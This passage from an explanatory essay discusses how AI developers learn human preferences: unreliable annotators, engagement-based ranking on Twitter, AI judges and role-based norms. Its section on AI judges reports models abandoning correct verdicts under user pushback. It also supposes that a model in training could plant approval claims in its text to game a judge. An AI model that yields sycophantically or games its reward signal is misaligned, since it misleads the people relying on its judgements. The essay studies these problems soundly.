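People are unreliable on some questions but not on others. In the kidney study, they almost never changed their answers on easy pairs. Reliability also depends on what people have to state. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable text features used as proxies for it.

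A nurse who says she cares about clarity probably prefers summaries that other nurses find clear, but the developer can't conclude that she wants shorter sentences. Text features such as sentence length may also have been poor measures of qualities like clarity, in which case people knew what they wanted but the features didn't capture it.

The claim about training is also only partly true. If people make mistakes equally often on every pair of drafts, their preference looks weaker in the data but isn't reversed, whereas a habit of choosing longer drafts can reverse it.

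Researchers also disagree about what counts as a stated preference. Chen and Zheng call the PRISM ratings revealed preferences, because people were reacting to real answers. Others would call them stated preferences, because somebody asked for them. If only general descriptions such as "I value clarity" count as stated preferences, developers who train on comparisons have already stopped relying on them. If every answer to a question counts, avoiding stated preferences would mean watching what people do when nobody asks.

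### Keeping the question and checking the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to keep asking people for their preferences, but to check what kind of answer they got before training on it. They would rely most on genuine preferences, which they say tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict the person's behavior.

A "no opinion" button could make the feedback more useful. Suppose the 60:40 split between the checklist and the paragraphs came from 20 nurses who answer the phones, all of whom chose the checklist, and 80 who guessed and split evenly. If those 80 had clicked "no opinion" instead, the developer would see 20 votes for the checklist and none against. He would have less data, but all of it would come from nurses who weren't guessing.

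The "no view" button can also remove real preferences. If all 100 nurses lean slightly towards the checklist, many of them may press the button because they don't feel strongly, and the developer loses a weak but useful preference. A worker in a hurry may press it on every difficult pair. Repeating items would help tell these cases apart, since a nurse with a slight preference should pick the checklist more often than not.

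Repeating a few items adds little expense, so cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Testing for the effect of wording costs more because someone has to write pairs of equivalent questions, but a developer can do this on a sample. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that were worded slightly differently but had the same meaning. A sample of a few hundred would be enough to detect a problem of that size.

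The more serious objection, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has shown that any of this improves a trained model, or how much checking a project needs before it makes a difference. Filtering out annotators also changes what the data contains, as the harm ratings showed. To test whether checking helps, a developer could spend the same budget twice, once on as many comparisons as it buys and once on fewer comparisons with checks. He could then train a reward model on each dataset and see which better predicts the drafts that nurses hand to patients.

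### Learning from what people do

That test treats the nurses' behaviour on the ward as the standard for judging their answers. It would be simpler to train on the behaviour directly. The system could record which drafts nurses send unchanged, which they rewrite and which they throw away. Nurses wouldn't need to put their preferences into words or please the person asking, and their decisions would affect real patients.

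Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found experimental support for learning from choices. They compared how well an AI could predict people's preferences from prompts people had written and from choices they had made. As few as two choices were as informative as a written prompt. Prompts did worse largely because people had difficulty putting their preferences into them. This gap was wider among people whose choices showed more of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. When judging which method worked better for them, people often picked the less accurate one.

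But the participants made those choices at researchers' request, much as annotators do. The experiment therefore gives good reason to prefer comparisons to written instructions, but much weaker reason to replace comparisons with records of unprompted behavior.

Unprompted behaviour has causes besides preference. A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may send a draft unchanged out of habit or because she has no time to edit it. She also can't choose a separate summary for the family doctor if the system never offers one. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with good information, more options and enough self-control. For instance, many people dislike how heated online debate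 has become but still respond to posts that outrage them.

#### What Twitter users chose and what they said they wanted

Social media companies have trained on behaviour for years, so their products show what it can lead to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

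The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the plain list of recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers for the recent tweets were spread.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
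| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | -0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so by that measure users preferred it. When asked, users liked its selection only slightly better overall, and liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The time data and the survey answers come from different studies, so Milli and colleagues didn't observe individuals lingering on tweets they said they didn't want. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is also unlike scrolling through a feed. Still, a company that looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect that its political selection was unpopular.

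The study doesn't show that stated preferences are always the better guide. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The list drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, likewise recommends ranking by stated preferences to supplement, rather than replace, ranking by engagement.

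#### Why behaviour needs an explanation

Even perfect records of behaviour leave a gap that more records can't fill. Many systems that infer preferences from choices assume that people are roughly rational. For two options, the usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added number, k, for how reliably a person chooses the option she values more:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-k × (UA - UB)))

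Here UA and UB are how much she values each option. With k = 0 she picks at random, and with a very large k she never makes a mistake.

Suppose a nurse sends Draft A 73% of the time. That fits k = 1 and a value gap of 1 in favour of A. It fits k = -1 and a gap of 1 in favour of B equally well, because the two minus signs cancel. In the second case, she tends to choose against her own preference. That is implausible for the nurse in general, but people do choose this way when they linger on a post they wish they hadn't seen.

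*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity. The developer has to make an assumption about when people act against their preferences. The most obvious way to check it is to ask them, for example by showing the nurse a draft she sent at the end of a shift and asking whether she would send it again. A developer can therefore use behaviour to correct what people say and to ask them fewer questions, but still needs some of their statements to interpret it.

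### AI judges in place of people

If people's answers and actions are both unreliable guides to their preferences, a developer may want to use a language model as the judge instead. Fatigue and worry about keeping a contract don't affect a model's judgments, and it can judge a million pairs of responses overnight.

On some tasks, AI judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each labelled 30 chatbot answers for whether they broke particular rules. They agreed with the AI judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9%. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used models in place of user interface design experts and found less agreement. The table gives Cohen's kappa for both studies.

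| Task and judge | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer break this rule? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Interface recommendations, GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Interface recommendations, GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The newer model did better, and the gap may well keep shrinking. In the interface study, GPT-5.5's kappa was 82% of the experts'. That figure probably overstates how close the model is to human level, because the model was predicting the majority's vote, while each expert was compared with a single colleague, whose vote is more erratic. The rule-breaking task also concerns a written rule, so high agreement on it is weak evidence that a model can predict which of two sound summaries a nurse would rather hand over.

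#### Whether the judges hold their ground

Wu also gave fifteen language models a version of the test in which people had mostly missed the answers he swapped. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied in one of two ways. In the first, he calmly named the wrong answer as the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had picked B). In the second, he named the model's choice correctly but said he thought the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider.

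Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false account, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. The models seemed to do much better than people, but they had their own explanation in front of them and the people did not. When Wu had the models give only a letter, without reasons, four of them accepted the false account significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

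Open pressure worked on nearly all the models. The median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. That figure excludes two of the fifteen models, because a coding error had mixed their two kinds of reply.

Changing a verdict when a person says what she prefers isn't necessarily a fault. Many of the pairs were close calls, and a judge that stands in for people has some reason to take her preference into account. Wu's models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also older or smaller than the best available now.

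*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly on questions with a known label, such as whether a text is toxic. When the researchers repeated a question, added irrelevant characters or changed the order of the arguments, the models changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts. Up to ten turns of scripted pushback changed 25 to 71%. A single claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32% of yes-or-no verdicts and moved 22% of ratings on a five-point scale by two points or more.

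Under scripted pushback, 56 to 63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, and the share rose to 70% when another model improvised arguments. The pushback may have been unrelated to the truth rather than especially effective against correct verdicts. A judge that starts out right on 60% of the questions and then changes its verdicts at random will go from right to wrong in 60% of the changes.

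The researchers deliberately chose difficult items and had no human group for comparison. They also point out that most AI judges give one verdict and never receive an objection, so the 2 to 9% figure is the most relevant to ordinary training. The models are steady by that measure, but the text they judge could still contain pressure. A system in training might learn to write that "three senior nurses have approved this summary" if that raised its score. Neither study tested for this.

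#### Steady judges can share a mistake

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, compared three AI judges with three human annotators. The AI judges all ranked the systems they were assessing in the same order, but the study concludes that they were following a pattern models share, not human judgement. If three models all favour long, polished summaries but no nurse does, their agreement makes the developer more confident in the wrong preference.

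He needs nurses' judgements to find out whether that has happened, and he may also need them to make the judge work. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether an AI agent had revealed something private or left out something it should have shared. The judges disagreed substantially at first. When the researchers showed them what people had said about the same prompts, every pair of judges agreed more, and their verdicts moved closer to labels that the researchers had checked carefully.

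AI judges therefore still need human statements. They apply those statements to more cases than people could judge, along with any errors in them. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine models had disagreed from the start, so a developer could let models handle the pairs they agree on and send the rest to nurses. The nurses should also get a random sample of the agreed pairs, because any mistake the models share would be in those pairs.

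### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Checks, behaviour and AI judges are all ways to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't aim at people's preferences in the first place. Their argument has five main steps.

1. People construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, and weigh these differently in different situations.
2. Preferences change as people learn, reflect and get used to what is available, and some options are too hard to compare for a person to rank them.
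3. An assistant that helps someone for years therefore has no single, complete set of preferences to satisfy.
4. Some preferences are ones an assistant shouldn't satisfy, such as an angry person's wish to hurt somebody.
5. So developers should train a system to meet the standards that fit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

They accept reward models for narrow jobs. Someone planning a trip or buying groceries usually knows how to trade price against comfort or quality, and a single score can represent that trade-off. Their concern is the general assistant, which they think should ideally admit when it is unsure what a person wants, and not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It should also respect other people's interests and the person's own values, which can outweigh an immediate request.

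One reply is that the assistant could aim for what a person would prefer if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when the nurse changes her mind because she has learned something, since her later view is better informed. But it doesn't help when a person deliberately takes up a new way of life or gets used to poor conditions, because neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed than the other.

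Another reply is that a good assistant's job is largely to do what its user wants, so the norms for that job still depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, but they distinguish this from learning how to help someone given those preferences. The norms cover only the second kind of learning.

In their view, developers already train on norms without describing it that way. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers may not like either, but she is judging how well each one meets a standard, so her choice is evidence about that standard. When asked which draft she preferred, the nurse picked the friendly half page without the blood test. This suggests that the hospital would do better to ask her which draft does what a discharge summary has to do, since that gives her more reason to think about what must happen in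 the coming week.

#### Whether the old difficulties come back

Somebody still has to say what a discharge summary should do. If nurses, doctors and patients negotiate the standards, they can have the same difficulties as annotators. A committee can overlook the weighing instruction, and a nurse whose manager appointed her to the committee may keep her objections to herself.

Principles may make the trouble with words even worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles far more easily than on a way to rank every outcome. They are probably right, but partly because principles are vague. The nurse and the family doctor will both agree that "A summary must be complete", even if she thinks that means including the instructions and he thinks it means including the test results. Similarly, Chen and Zheng found that knowing which abstract quality a person values did little to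 predict which concrete features she would reward.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms that those people would hypothetically agree on. People then wouldn't have to negotiate, but somebody would still have to predict the result from what they have said and done. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving each group its own system where one group's choice barely affects anyone else. The hospital could do this for summaries, with one system for patients and another for doctors, but not for a rule about what relatives may read.

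Norms still have practical advantages over annotators' comparisons of outputs. A hospital might need thirty norms for its summaries, rather than thousands of comparisons, so it can interview people about each norm and read the wording back to them. Some norms already exist in law and professional codes, so nobody has to recall them unaided. People can also argue about a written norm and change it, whereas an annotator never learns what her comparisons contributed to.

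Negotiators can also decide whose judgement should count for more. Pooled comparisons give every annotator's judgement the same weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose annotators to judge harm from the groups most directly affected, who often know more about it. For discharge summaries, that would mean asking patients who had to return to hospital.

People therefore still have difficulties stating their preferences, but they face fewer of them and have time to deal with them. A developer can test an agreed standard like any other fit criterion before training on it. If the nurse and the family doctor pass different drafts as "complete", they have agreed only on the standard's wording.
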